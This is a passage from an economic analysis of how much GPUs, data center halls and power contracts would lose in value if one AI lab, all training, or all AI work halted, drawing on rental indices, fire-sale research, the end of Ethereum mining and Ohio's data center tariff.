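| H200 | 44% | 33% |
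| B200 | 54% | 31% |

The A100 does very well here for a design that would be more than eleven years old at the end of a five-year contract. But the B200, which accounts for far more of the industry's computing power, would lose about two-thirds of its rent by the fourth year even without a halt, so a fair estimate of what a halt destroys has to count only the loss beyond that decline.

Ornn cautions that its analysts produced the long-term prices and nobody has to trade at them, and that the occupancy figures cover only on-demand capacity that providers list. The figures therefore omit any A100 that its owner has unplugged or keeps for internal work. Ornn set out to show that demand for open-weight models (those that anyone may download and run) extends the life of old chips, but it concedes that it has not established this as the cause. Another explanation is that customers who could not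 get Blackwell chips settled for older ones, as 정 reports for the H100. If so, the A100's rent depends on a shortage of newer chips, and that shortage would end if a halt freed many of them.

Ornn also has a business to promote. It runs a market in compute, and the Intercontinental Exchange plans to offer futures based on Ornn's index, according to Axios' *Wall Street wants to trade AI compute like oil* (2026). Lenders and traders will use such products more readily if they believe old GPUs have lasting value. Ornn's competitors also have businesses to promote, to some extent. The founder of Silicon Data also runs Compute Exchange, and SemiAnalysis says in *The Great GPU Shortage* that it helps AI labs find GPUs to rent.

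Oracle said in September that it was renewing contracts for four-year-old GPUs at 20 percent more than the original price. But Microsoft declined to renew a rental of older Nvidia chips from Oracle and has been turning off the capacity in recent months because it no longer met Microsoft's specifications, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Winding Down Oracle Deal to Rent AI Cloud Capacity* (2026).

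The 20 percent premium on renewals is compatible with Microsoft's departure. Customers who renew are the ones who still find the chips useful, so the premium is an average over a favorable sample. Microsoft's departure reflects the view of one demanding customer, which buys so many newer chips that it has less use for old ones than most customers do. The price at which Oracle re-lets the capacity Microsoft gave up would be a better test, but Oracle says only that demand remains strong, including for earlier generations.

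### Are rents high because credit is scarce?

At November's prices, buying chips to rent out looks very profitable. Suppose that electricity, space and staff cost $0.30 an hour for an H100 and that customers rent it 90 percent of the time. At $2.95 an hour, a refurbished H100 bought for $30,750 would pay for itself in a year and a half. A new B300, Blackwell's later version, costs about $68,000 in a complete server and rents for $10.85 an hour, so it would pay for itself in about ten months. Profits this high should lead more people to buy chips and rent them out until rents fall. One theory is that they don't because they cannot borrow the money.

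Credit is tight for some AI compute companies. *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that CoreWeave pays about 7 percent on most of its debt because its customers have strong credit ratings, but buyers of its ordinary bonds now want 15 to 16 percent. SemiAnalysis' *how to price a gpu loan* adds that many banks still lend only when a highly rated company is the customer or guarantees the deal. Projects without such a company may never get built.

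Interest alone explains little of the rent. If an owner pays off the $40,555 price of a new H100 in equal payments over five years, they need $1.25 per rented hour at 7 percent interest, or $1.53 at 15 percent. The $0.28 difference is a tenth of the H100's rent. For a B300, the difference is $0.47, less than a twentieth of its rent. Projects that lenders reject could affect rent more, because each one leaves fewer chips on the market, but nobody seems to have counted them.

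The timing also does not fit well with scarce credit as the main cause of high rents. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, expects rising borrowing costs to make AI more expensive to provide. If scarce credit had been the main cause, rents should have kept climbing in November. By Ornn's measure, rents for the H200 and B200 fell from peaks they had reached that month.

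The prices of long contracts suggest a simpler explanation, that owners don't expect today's rents to last. Cape Fear Advisors put the cost of building a site, spread over five years, at $8.6 million to $11.4 million per megawatt a year. A five-year contract at $9.7 million barely covers that. The ten-month payback is available only to someone who can buy at today's price, find powered space immediately and rent the chip out month by month before rents fall.

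Scarce credit would still matter in a halt, mainly to a firm that tried to sell its chips outright, because a neocloud that borrows at 15 percent cannot bid much for a used cluster. The firm could avoid this problem by renting the chips out instead, since a tenant pays monthly and does not need a large loan.

### One cluster, two changes of tenant

The closest case to a single-firm halt is Colossus 1, a SpaceX data center with more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, ran into delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other sites. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, reported that SpaceX rented the site to Anthropic, a direct competitor, for $1.25 billion a month. That is about $7.80 per GPU-hour, far above what Ornn's index showed for an H200 even in September. SpaceX was giving up a building rather than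 a line of research, but a halting firm would hope for the same outcome, in which a rival takes the entire site and pays a premium.

The second change of tenant looks less favorable. Anthropic will reportedly not renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s, and SpaceX is offering them to new customers from early 2027 at around $5 an hour. That is 23 percent below the November 24 market price of $6.53, according to 自由時報's *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026). The Taiwanese newspaper was relaying a SemiAnalysis client report, which neither company had confirmed. According to the same report, SpaceX is also cutting the rent on small Blackwell clusters from about $15 to between $10 and $12, in line with what large customers pay. SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, disputes that demand is weak. He said in IT之家's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商* (2026) that Google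 wanted to rent more capacity and that Anthropic very probably did too.

Part of the 23 percent may be a price for later delivery, since long contracts show that the market expects rents to decline. Even so, the discount is large for 50,000 H200s, which are only about 0.4 percent of the computing power Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. Other supply was arriving at the same time. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus in late November. In December, brokers told the same outlet that some AI start-ups had overcommitted (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*). By Ornn's figures, the H200 fell 16 percent from its November peak, the B200 9 percent, and the B300 24 percent from a peak in mid-October. The H200 then rose 15 percent in a week, according to the EconoTimes figures, so it is hard to call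 this a collapse.

All of these prices come from a market in which nearly everyone is still training and selling AI. An index records what the latest customers paid for the latest chips, which is a reasonable guide to what one more cluster would fetch but a less reliable one for a large fleet. Half of OpenAI's fleet is 870,000 H100-equivalents, 17 times the size of the H200 lot that SpaceX is discounting. Multiplying November's rent by the number of chips in the world doesn't give their value in a general halt, because owners would all be offering their chips at once.

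### When the best buyers are in trouble too

Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny worked out the underlying theory in *Liquidation Values and Debt Capacity* (1992). When a firm has to sell a specialized asset, its rivals usually value the asset most, because they know how to run it and have the rest of the business around it. But whatever forced the sale, such as a recession or a collapse in demand, has probably hit the rivals too. They may lack cash or credit, and antitrust law may stop the healthiest of them from buying. The firm may then have to sell to outsiders, who must hire people who understand the asset, cannot easily judge its condition, and bid low for fear of overpaying. The price then falls below the asset's value in its best use, which economists call a fire sale.

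This problem barely arises if only one firm halts, because its rivals remain busy and want compute, as Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1 suggests. But the highest bidder is likely to be a lab doing the work that the halting firm considered dangerous. A firm that refuses to supply such labs has to accept whatever banks, drug companies and smaller developers will pay, so an owner can get the full redeployment value of its chips only if it is willing to speed up its competitors.

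If all firms stopped, even a cash-rich lab would not bid for chips, because it would have no permitted work for them. Shleifer and Vishny did not need to consider this case. In a recession, an airline can still use another jet if somebody will lend it the money, so cheap credit can end a fire sale. In a general halt, the low price would accurately reflect what the chips could earn, and emergency lending to possible buyers would do little to raise it. A halt on training alone would be milder. All labs would have surplus chips at once, but they could still run inference and so would have some reason to bid.

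### Aerospace plants, airliners and bankrupt companies

Past sales give some idea of the size of the losses. In *Displaced Capital* (2001), Valerie Ramey and Matthew Shapiro studied equipment from three large aerospace plants in southern California that closed in the 1990s, after the end of the Cold War reduced demand for military aircraft. On average, the equipment sold for about 28 percent of its replacement cost, after adjusting for inflation and ordinary wear. Specialized equipment sold for a smaller fraction than general-purpose equipment, and winding down and selling took years. Other aerospace companies bought more than their normal share even though the industry was shrinking, as Shleifer and Vishny would predict, but some equipment found other uses, including a wind tunnel that ended up serving customers such as bicycle helmet designers.

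AI chips are easier to move and much more standardized than an aerospace plant's equipment, which should help their resale price. But machine tools have buyers in many industries, while chips would have very few buyers in a general halt. A sale that took years would also reduce the price of chips more, because they have much shorter lives than machine tools.

Aircraft are closer to GPUs in being mobile and standardized, and Todd Pulvino used them to isolate the effect of a seller's finances on price in *Do Asset Fire Sales Exist?* (1998). He estimated the normal price of used narrow-body jets sold between 1978 and 1991 from their model, age and similar features, then compared it with what sellers received. Airlines short of money received about 14 percent less than the normal price. Banks and other financial institutions paid about 30 percent less than normal during downturns. Airlines with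 money bought more planes when prices were low, which keeps prices from falling further in a fire sale.

Pulvino's discounts suggest roughly what a lab might lose if it alone stopped and needed money quickly, since the airlines in his study sold their jets while others were still flying. The discounts are a much weaker guide to losses if every lab stopped. Even in the worst downturn of those years, most jets had passengers to carry, and no regulator had forbidden airlines to fly them.

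Amir Kermani and Yueran Ma studied a wider range of industries in *Asset Specificity of Nonfinancial Firms* (2023). When an American company reorganizes in bankruptcy, it has to estimate what its creditors would receive if it closed and sold everything instead. Kermani and Ma collected these estimates and found that in the average industry, plant, property and equipment would sell for 35 percent of book value. The percentage depended heavily on physical features, especially whether buyers could move the asset, how long it would last and how far the owner had customized it. Accelerators are easy to move but don't last long, and how customized they are depends on the chip. The companies filing these estimates want their creditors to accept a reorganization, so they have a reason to understate what liquidation would bring. Still, 35 percent is not far from the 28 percent that Ramey and Shapiro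 found in completed sales.

### What happened when Ethereum mining ended

Something close to a general halt has already happened with GPUs. Until September 15, 2022, owners of graphics cards could earn new Ethereum coins by running calculations that secured the cryptocurrency's network. On that day, Ethereum switched to a method that doesn't need those calculations, and every Ethereum miner lost that work at once.

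Mining other coins with the same cards paid very little by comparison. Ethereum had been issuing about 13,000 coins a day to miners, worth around $21 million at $1,600 each. Ethereum Classic, the best-known alternative, paid out some 17,000 a day at roughly $35 each, or $0.6 million, less than 3 percent as much. Miners rushed to it anyway, and its total computing power rose several-fold within a day. But the network pays the same total however many cards take part, so each newcomer reduced everyone's income. Many miners switched their machines off because the rewards no longer covered the electricity.

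Graphics card prices fell sharply, but not to zero. Nvidia's RTX 3080, a gaming card that launched at $699, resold for more than twice that in 2021 and for less than its launch price by the autumn of 2022. Most of the fall came before Ethereum ended mining in September. Cryptocurrencies had been losing value since late 2021, and miners knew the switch was coming, so we can't tell from the prices how much the switch itself contributed. The prices do suggest that owners start selling as soon as they expect a halt, and that a long public negotiation over one would lower chip prices well before any rule took effect.

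Gamers kept up the resale price of mining cards because they could use them in ordinary PCs. Data center accelerators have no such second group of buyers. An H100 cannot drive a monitor, and many newer systems need liquid cooling.

Some miners did move into AI. CoreWeave began as an Ethereum miner in 2017 and was renting out GPUs for other work before mining ended. HIVE, a Canadian miner with about 38,000 Nvidia cards, began offering some of them for AI and other computing. But the AI business that made CoreWeave large runs on data center chips it bought for AI. The miners carried over mostly their experience and some of their sites, and the old cards played a minor part. The timing of the boom that rescued these companies was also pure luck, as ChatGPT appeared about eleven weeks after Ethereum mining ended.

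### Nvidia's H20 charge

In a smaller case, Nvidia's H20 lost value during a chip shortage. Nvidia designed the H20 for China, to stay within American export limits. It has about 15 percent of the H100's 8-bit arithmetic speed but slightly faster memory, so it suits inference better than training. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a license to sell the chip in China. Nvidia warned investors of a charge of up to $5.5 billion for chips in stock and for supplies it had promised to buy. The final charge was lower, at $4.5 billion, because Nvidia could reuse some of the materials.

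In the following quarter, Nvidia sold about $650 million worth of H20s to a customer outside China and reversed $180 million of the charge, so there was some demand elsewhere, but not much. Before the restriction, Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion worth in a single quarter, nearly all of it to China, where customers could not legally buy the better Nvidia chips available elsewhere. The H20 lost much of its value because the restriction cut off all its intended buyers at once, even though the rest of the world was competing for GPUs. A custom chip that only one or two labs can program would be in a similar position if those labs stopped.

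### A rough estimate for each halt

A simple model can estimate how far rents would fall in these cases. Suppose a halt frees a share x of the world's accelerators, and the remaining users want e percent more chips for every 1 percent that rents fall (e is the elasticity of demand). For those users to take up all the freed chips, rents must fall to (1 − x)^(1/e) times their old level.

Nobody has measured e reliably. At e = 1, spending on chips stays the same whatever the price. This roughly fits the token market, where Phillips reports that falling prices have brought a surge in use but slower growth in spending. Demand may respond much less in the first few months, when customers have not had time to find new uses. November's discounts also suggest this, since small additions to supply seemed to go with price falls of 10 to 20 percent. The table therefore also gives results for values of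 e between 0.5 and 2.

It uses these assumptions:

- In a single-firm halt, the firm frees 5 to 7.5 percent of world capacity, which was OpenAI's research and training share at the end of 2025.
- In a training halt, all labs together free 30 percent.
- In a general halt, recommendation systems, simulation and other permitted work keep 10 to 20 percent of the chips busy, and everything else becomes surplus.
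- An H100 rents for $2.95 an hour and costs $0.30 an hour to run. Its value is proportional to the difference, and the fall in rent lasts for the rest of its life.

| | Fall in rent at e = 1 | Fall in rent for e from 2 to 0.5 | Fall in the chip's value at e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-firm halt | 5–7.5% | 3–14% | 6–8% |
| Training halt | 30% | 16–51% | 33% |
| General halt | 80–90% | 55% or more | 89–100% |

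The last column falls faster than rents because running costs stay the same. At a rent of $0.30, the upper end of the general-halt estimate, the chip earns its owner nothing after running costs, so the owner may as well switch it off.

If only one firm stopped, the figures probably overstate the value of its chips a little for the first few months. A lab that put hundreds of thousands of chips on the market in one month would have to offer a discount like SpaceX's, or a larger one if it needed cash as badly as the airlines Pulvino studied. The discount should disappear quickly, because the industry normally adds that much capacity in under a month. If the chips are Trainium or another design that few outsiders can program, the discount could be much larger and last longer.

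The training-halt estimate leaves out later changes in supply and demand, which could matter more than the initial shock. Factories would continue to deliver chips that customers had already ordered. *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh, 2026) notes that JPMorgan expected shipments of AI chips to rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027. Meanwhile, demand might grow more slowly without better models to sell. Tunguz found that jumps in the B200's rent since September 2025 have coincided with major model releases, though this does not prove that the releases caused them. If capacity continued to grow at 2.6 times a year for six months and demand did not grow, rents would be 57 percent below their old level, and the chip would have lost 63 percent of its value. Prompt cuts in orders would prevent much of this decline.

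The weakest assumption for the general halt is the share of chips that permitted work could keep in use, because Meta and Google publish no figure for their recommendation systems. If the share were 30 percent, rents would fall by 70 percent and the chip's value by 78 percent. That is still a bigger loss than Ramey and Shapiro found in the aerospace plants, which seems reasonable given how few other industries use accelerators. Owners could recover a little by stripping servers for ordinary memory modules, drives and processors, but the fast memory that makes up much of an AI chip's cost is built into the chip's package and has no practical second use.

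Buyers' beliefs about how long the halt will last could change any of these numbers. An accelerator with four good years left loses roughly a quarter of its value if it sits idle for one year and then returns to its old rent, but nearly everything if the halt is permanent. Investors who expected a general halt to collapse would buy chips cheaply and store them, so a high price for idle accelerators would be a sign that buyers did not expect the halt to last.

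## Can the data centers and their power be put to other uses?

The buildings and power supply of an AI site outlast its chips by many years and could in principle remain useful even if AI work ended. The power supply is easier to reuse than the buildings. A grid connection has many possible users, and companies now wait years for one. The buildings are more specialized because developers now design halls closely around AI chips.

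### How an AI hall differs from an ordinary one

The computers in a data center stand in racks, cabinets about two meters tall. Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026*, found that the most common power draw for a site's typical rack was 4 to 5 kilowatts. The average was 11 kilowatts, or 7.8 without a few very power-dense sites. Loizeau (2026), in *Building AI data centres at half the cost*, says a rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips draws up to 142 kilowatts and expects the next generation to draw 220.

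Most of the other differences follow from this one. Air cannot carry heat away from such a rack fast enough, so pipes bring liquid directly to the chips. The racks are also much heavier. In Bisnow's *Retrofits Of Older Data Centers Are Not Part Of Developers' AI Playbook*, an engineer compares the weight of one to that of a Ford F-150 pickup truck. Chips working on the same training run also start and stop together, which causes large swings in power use. According to *Integrated Design Principles*, from the cooling engineers' society ASHRAE, designers are moving toward 800-volt direct current because of these loads. Ordinary servers cannot use that current without converters.

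AI halls often have less backup power than ordinary halls, which serve customers such as banks, for whom even a short outage is expensive. Ordinary halls typically have two complete power paths, batteries for the whole load, and enough diesel generators to run the site indefinitely. A training run can restart from its last saved state, so an outage may erase only minutes of work. Loizeau reports that neoclouds therefore share reserve equipment among several halls and, in countries with reliable grids, often do without generators for the GPUs. Together with smaller buildings and factory-made parts, this brings their capital cost per megawatt to roughly half that of a conventional cloud facility.

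| | AI hall | Ordinary hall | If an ordinary tenant moves in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power per rack | 142 kW, soon 220 kW | Usually 5–20 kW | Floor space runs out long before power does |
| Cooling | Mostly liquid at 30–45°C | Air, chilled by water at about 20°C | Liquid pipes stand idle; the hall may need chillers |
| Floor | Very strong | Lighter | Stronger than necessary |
| Backup power | Often partial | Full | The owner must add batteries and generators |
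| Location | Wherever power is available | Usually near users | Nobody can change it |

### What an ordinary cloud company could use

A hall needs no conversion when one AI company replaces another. If training halted, most halls would stay in use for inference, though some customers would want more reliable power. Loizeau expects that owners will have to retrofit some existing halls for time-critical inference even without a halt. Only a general halt would force owners to look for tenants that don't need accelerators.

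A hall that supplies 100 megawatts to GB300 racks holds about 700 of them. If ordinary racks drawing 10 to 20 kilowatts each replaced them one for one, the hall would use only 7 to 14 megawatts, leaving at least 86 percent of the power unused. Cooling is less of a constraint. In Data Center Frontier's *DCF Trends Summit 2025*, Phill Lawson-Shanks of the operator Aligned Data Centers says that liquid may remove only 60 to 70 percent of the heat in a dense hall. In that case, the air system must already handle the other 30 to 40 megawatts, which is more than the ordinary racks would produce.

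A cloud company could leave less of the electrical equipment idle by installing denser servers. Donnellan and colleagues found that operators most often attribute their densest racks to business software such as databases, rather than AI. At 40 kilowatts per rack, the same hall would use 28 megawatts. The owner could also build more halls on the same land and connect them to the existing substation. Loizeau puts the building at about 15 percent of a site's capital cost, so extra floor space is cheap compared with the electrical equipment it would bring back into use.

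Most published prices are for the opposite conversion, from an ordinary hall to an AI hall. GIXtools' *Moving AI workloads off the cloud?* gives $4 million to $8 million per megawatt, about a quarter to a half of what Lee and Greenbaum assume for a new data center. The people Bisnow interviewed still think this conversion is rarely worthwhile, mainly because older halls lack the liquid cooling, power and strong floors that AI needs. One would rather build on new land next door. An AI hall already has these features, so an owner converting it to an ordinary hall would pay for floor space, air cooling and backup instead. Loizeau's stripped-down sites cost half as much as conventional ones, so upgrading one to the conventional standard could cost at most about as much as building it did.

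Distance from users is harder to fix. Alvarez & Marsal's *Rethinking AI Demand Part 1* (2025) draws on interviews with people who plan or lease capacity for the largest cloud companies. One former planner wanted space within 10 milliseconds of a population center, and preferably within three, enough time for a signal to travel about 300 kilometers through fiber and back. She saw little durability in sites that were good only for training. A vice president at a company that builds and leases data centers was more optimistic, saying, "These aren't one-trick ponies." That company has an interest in saying so, but several of the cloud companies were already paying to put training sites closer to cities so they would be easier to reuse.

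In a general halt, the bigger obstacle to reuse would be the number of data halls. In 2020, before the AI boom, the five largest American buyers' capital spending was about an eighth of what they were expected to spend in 2026, and the 2020 figure included Amazon's warehouses. If ordinary cloud computing went back to growing at its 2020 pace, it would need only a small part of the space now being built. Halls near cities would fill first, and some remote sites might never find a tenant.

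### How Abilene changed tenants

A planned data center expansion in Texas has already passed from one AI company to another. The developer Crusoe is building a campus in Abilene whose first eight buildings are for Oracle and OpenAI. The two companies considered expanding it but dropped the plan, and OpenAI confirmed its withdrawal in March 2026. On March 27, Crusoe announced that Microsoft would take two additional buildings and a new power plant beside them (O'Brien, 2026, *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want*).

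OpenAI's head of compute infrastructure said the company had chosen to put the capacity elsewhere. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft snaps up Texas data center that Oracle and OpenAI left behind*, Bloomberg had reported that financing talks stalled and that OpenAI's needs had changed, while Oracle disputed reports of delays at the site. The expansion provides about 700 megawatts, which would cost around $28 billion to build and equip at the prices used earlier.

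This is encouraging for a company thinking of stopping alone, because a direct competitor took over a very large project within weeks. But Oracle and OpenAI left while they were still negotiating, so the episode shows how easily a company can drop a plan and is weak evidence of how easily it could leave a lease it has signed. Crusoe also had not yet built most of what Microsoft was taking. A new tenant at that stage can still choose the cooling and layout, which is much cheaper than altering a finished hall.

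Abilene does not show what a change of use would cost, because Microsoft wanted its buildings there for the same kind of work as OpenAI. Crusoe calls them an "AI factory". Nobody has published the rent, so Microsoft may have received a discount. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, expects a glut of computing capacity and falling prices by 2027 or 2028, and looks forward to renting cheaply then. If he is right, the next developer to lose a tenant will have to accept worse terms from a replacement, even without a halt.

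### Bitcoin mines that became AI sites

The developers in Abilene first planned a cryptocurrency mine, then redesigned it after ChatGPT set off the AI boom. Elsewhere, owners have converted mines that were already running. Unlike the Ethereum miners' graphics cards, bitcoin machines use chips that can perform only one calculation. A bitcoin miner who moves into AI therefore has to replace all the computing hardware and can reuse only the site.

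Bitcoin mining sites often had considerable value for AI. Core Scientific, one of the largest American miners, filed for bankruptcy in December 2022. In 2024 it signed 12-year contracts to house CoreWeave's GPUs at sites it had built for mining. At its Lake Mariner site in western New York, beside a coal-fired power station that closed in 2020, TeraWulf mined bitcoin and then began leasing space for AI. The coal plant's transmission lines made the site attractive for both uses. Loizeau lists old mining sites among the places where neoclouds now build, because the grid connection is already there.

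The conversions kept only the land, the substation and the right to draw power. The old buildings were mostly sheds with large fans, commonly costing less than $1 million per megawatt, and the new tenants needed something far more expensive. The conversions are therefore good evidence that powered land remains useful after its first use ends, but they provide almost no evidence about whether an AI hall costing $15 million per megawatt would.

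They also took place during a boom. In December 2022, when bitcoin prices were low and the AI boom had barely begun, the miner Argo sold its Helios site in Texas to Galaxy Digital for $65 million. Helios had about 180 megawatts in operation, so Galaxy paid roughly $360,000 per megawatt, including the buildings. Galaxy later leased the site to CoreWeave and did very well. Argo had the same power connection, but it needed cash and sold a year or two too early to benefit from AI demand.

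AI sites could not all go back to mining. The bitcoin network, like Ethereum when it had miners, pays them a fixed total, now about 450 new coins a day. At $100,000 a coin, that is $16.4 billion a year worldwide. Cape Fear Advisors' figures imply that 1.7 gigawatts of AI capacity would earn as much on the cheapest five-year contracts. Existing miners already compete for this money, so if AI work halted generally, bitcoin could support a few sites with very cheap electricity and hardly any others.

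### Power purchase agreements and the Crane reactor

AI companies often sign long-term agreements to buy power from a particular wind farm, solar farm or reactor. In a physical agreement, the buyer takes the electricity and can usually resell what it doesn't need. In a financial one, the plant sells its electricity on the wholesale market, and the buyer pays or receives the difference between the market price and a fixed price. Either way, the electricity goes into a shared grid, so if the buyer's data center closes, other customers use it without anyone having to arrange a transfer.

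If the market price p is below the fixed price s, the buyer still owes money, and its yearly loss on a volume q is q × (s − p). Many agreements let the buyer transfer the contract to another company, usually with the seller's consent and only if the new buyer's credit is good enough. The former planner whom Alvarez & Marsal interviewed thought a company with unwanted power could reduce the size of its agreement or use a transfer clause. The terms are mostly private, so it is hard to know how many buyers have that option.

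One example is the Crane Clean Energy Center in Pennsylvania, the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island. Its owner closed it in 2019 because it was losing money. In 2024 the power company Constellation agreed to restart it and sell the output to Microsoft for 20 years. Crane can generate 835 megawatts, or about 6.6 million megawatt-hours a year if it runs 90 percent of the time. The companies have not published the price, but at an assumed $100 per megawatt-hour, Microsoft would pay about $660 million a year.

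- If Microsoft alone stopped using AI and the market price were $60, it would lose about $260 million a year on the agreement.
- If a general halt removed so much demand that the price fell to $35, the loss would be about $430 million a year.

The larger figure is what Anthropic pays SpaceX for about ten days' use of Colossus 1. Microsoft could easily afford it, but a start-up with several such agreements might not be able to. If a buyer went bankrupt, the generator would have to sell its power at the market price. Doing so at Crane would bring back the problem that closed the reactor in 2019. The US Energy Department would share the risk because it has lent the project $1 billion.

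Reactors can find customers besides data centers, at least at today's prices. Rural electric cooperatives that supply homes, farms and businesses have contracted to buy power from Palisades, a Michigan nuclear plant whose owner also decided to restart it. But cooperatives sign such contracts partly because they expect electricity to become scarce, and AI is one of the main reasons to expect that.

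### Minimum charges in Ohio

A utility that builds lines and substations for a data center needs many years of payments to recover the cost. If the data center closes early, the utility's other customers may have to cover the unpaid cost. Utilities have therefore begun writing special tariffs, which are published prices and terms for a whole class of customers. In 2025 Virginia's largest utility, Dominion, proposed a tariff with a 14-year minimum term and an exit fee, according to EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry.

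AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* took effect in July 2025 and covers new data centers of 25 megawatts or more. A customer can increase its capacity over up to four years, and the contract then runs for another eight. Throughout, customers the size of those building for AI must pay for at least 85 percent of their reserved capacity, even if they use none of it. This minimum applies to charges for the wires, so a customer that switches off its servers still saves the cost of the electricity. The version now in force keeps the same terms (AEP Ohio, 2026).

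Suppose an AI company reserves 200 megawatts, takes four years to build up to it, and then stops using the power. It must still pay for at least 170 megawatts, which comes to $20.4 million a year at an illustrative charge of $10 per kilowatt a month. The tariff allows the company to leave only after the fifth year at full capacity, for a fee equal to three more years of minimum charges. The company therefore owes eight years of minimum charges, or $163 million, whether it leaves early or stays until the contract ends.

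That is about 2 percent of the cost of building and equipping a site of this size. It would not stop a wealthy company from halting, but the company would not save the money by halting, as with a take-or-pay contract.

The company can ask AEP Ohio to move up to a quarter of its capacity to another data center under the same tariff, which would cut its debt by about $41 million. It cannot sell the capacity for a profit, because both companies must attest that the recipient paid only the costs of the transfer. If only one firm halts, another will probably want the capacity. In a general halt, the option would be worthless because every eligible recipient would have halted too.

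If the company cannot pay, AEP Ohio uses the company's collateral. Customers without strong credit ratings and plenty of cash must provide collateral when they sign, equal to half of the minimum charges over the entire contract. In this case, that is about $111 million. After each year the customer pays on time, the required collateral falls by that year's charges. By the end of the fourth year, only about $53 million is left to cover the $163 million still owed. Unless the bankrupt company's estate or a new customer pays the remaining $110 million, AEP Ohio could ask the state's regulator to let it recover the money from its other customers.

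The regulator seems to have understood that many data centers might fail together. In the order that EPRI quotes, it found that they bring "systematic, data center industry-wide risks" that other customers do not. Longer contracts and collateral are a sensible response, but collateral works best when one customer fails and the next in the queue takes over the lines, and there would be no next customer in an industry-wide halt.

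Other customers are least protected against losses on the data centers that will connect first, because data centers that signed up before the tariff took effect do not have to follow it. AEP Ohio says this could change. According to News From The States, an AEP witness testified that the company had already agreed to connect 4,000 megawatts of data centers by 2030, as much as all of central Ohio used at its peak in 2023. Vorys' *Public Utilities Commission of Ohio Authorizes Tariff for AEP Ohio's Data Center*, a law firm's summary, puts the previous minimum at 65 percent of capacity.

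A company that cancels before its connection is ready must repay AEP Ohio's full construction costs, but AEP Ohio (2025) told applicants in a letter that this covers only local work. The projects also depend on a new high-voltage line from Indiana. The regional grid operator would select the line, and customers across a wider area would share its cost. The line would be built largely to serve the data centers, so if they never opened, those customers could be left paying for it.

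Manufacturers opposed the tariff for a different reason. According to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *AEP Hits Record Earnings, Data Center Tariff Positions AEP for Even More* (2025), an expert witness for the state's manufacturing lobby said it could "create several billion dollars in new costs to customers". The article also notes that minimum charges were raising AEP's revenue. The settlement partly addresses this complaint. According to Power Magazine, AEP Ohio must record exit fees and seized collateral as a liability, with interest, and then propose to the regulator what to do with the money. This keeps the utility from recovering its transmission costs twice, though it would not help if a failed customer left too little money to cover them.

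### Gas plants next to the data center

Developers who cannot wait for the grid increasingly build their own gas plants. Microsoft's part of the Abilene campus will have a 900-megawatt plant, and Oracle and OpenAI's part has a 350-megawatt one. Oracle describes the smaller plant as a backup because those buildings draw mainly on the grid. At Lee and Greenbaum's figure of $2,500 per kilowatt, the larger plant would cost about $2.25 billion.

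A gas plant is easy to reuse if the next tenant also needs a lot of electricity. The plant stays with the site, and most of its running cost is fuel, which the owner stops buying when the plant is idle unless a pipeline contract requires otherwise. Selling the power off-site is harder because the plant needs a grid connection that can export power as well as import it, and the grid operator has to study whether nearby lines can carry the exports. A developer who built the plant to avoid waiting for the grid may therefore have to wait anyway.

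The turbines can be resold, especially those small enough to move by truck. Manufacturers have long backlogs, so a used turbine should sell well if only one company stops. After a general halt it would probably sell for much less, because many of those orders are for data centers. The owner and its lenders bear the loss. Other electricity customers are mostly protected because the utility did not build the plant.

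| Power supply | Can the AI company pass it on? | Who else could use it? | Who pays if the AI company stops? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power purchase agreement, including Crane | Often, with the seller's consent | Anyone on the same grid | The AI company, then the generator and its lenders |
| Utility service under AEP Ohio's tariff | Up to 25%, without profit | Another data center; in time, other large users | The AI company, then its collateral, then possibly other customers |
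| On-site gas plant | Yes, with the site; the turbines separately | The next tenant, or the grid if the connection allows | The owner and its lenders |

### What is a grid connection worth?

A site already connected to the grid is valuable because a new connection takes so long to get. In a November 2025 letter, AEP Ohio told the developers of 36 proposed data centers that it could not serve any of their 13,023 megawatts of demand before about the end of 2031. A third of that demand would wait until around 2033, and even this was only a planning estimate. JLL's *2026 Global Data Center Outlook* (2026) also describes waits of several years and forecasts that power will matter more than location or cost when companies choose a site.

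However, the queue exaggerates how many companies are really waiting. Developers had proposed about 30,000 megawatts of data centers to AEP Ohio before the tariff. Fewer than half of those megawatts remained once developers had to control a specific site, pay for a study and face a 12-year contract. The study fee was at most $100,000, which is trivial for a data center project, so many of the dropped proposals were probably speculative or duplicated proposals in other states.

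A good power connection can help sell a site, but it cannot make up for the loss of the chips inside. Morgan Lewis' *Adaptive Reuse of Vacant Real Estate for Data Centers* (2025) describes a former office headquarters in Chicago that sold for $12 million in July 2024 and for $40 million the following year, after its owners had secured more electricity and started preparing it for conversion into a 33-megawatt data center. The increase comes to about $850,000 per megawatt. That is more than twice what Galaxy paid per megawatt for all of Helios, but only about 2 percent of the $40 million per megawatt that a fully equipped AI site costs.

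The November 2026 elections may make existing grid connections scarcer. Thomas (2026), in *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers*, counted nine states whose governors or governors-elect had paused or promised to pause new data centers. Developers plan 158.6 gigawatts in those states, more than half of it in Texas, where the sitting governor began pausing grid approvals and permits in August. The Information's *Blue Wave Could Engulf Data Center Industry* counted 12 states, including some where the race was still undecided. Stock and Thornton (2026), in *Some 40% of US Planned Data Center Capacity Is in States Wanting*, reported that voters had also approved, or were on course to approve, 46 local measures that slow development, including at least 17 outright bans on large data centers.

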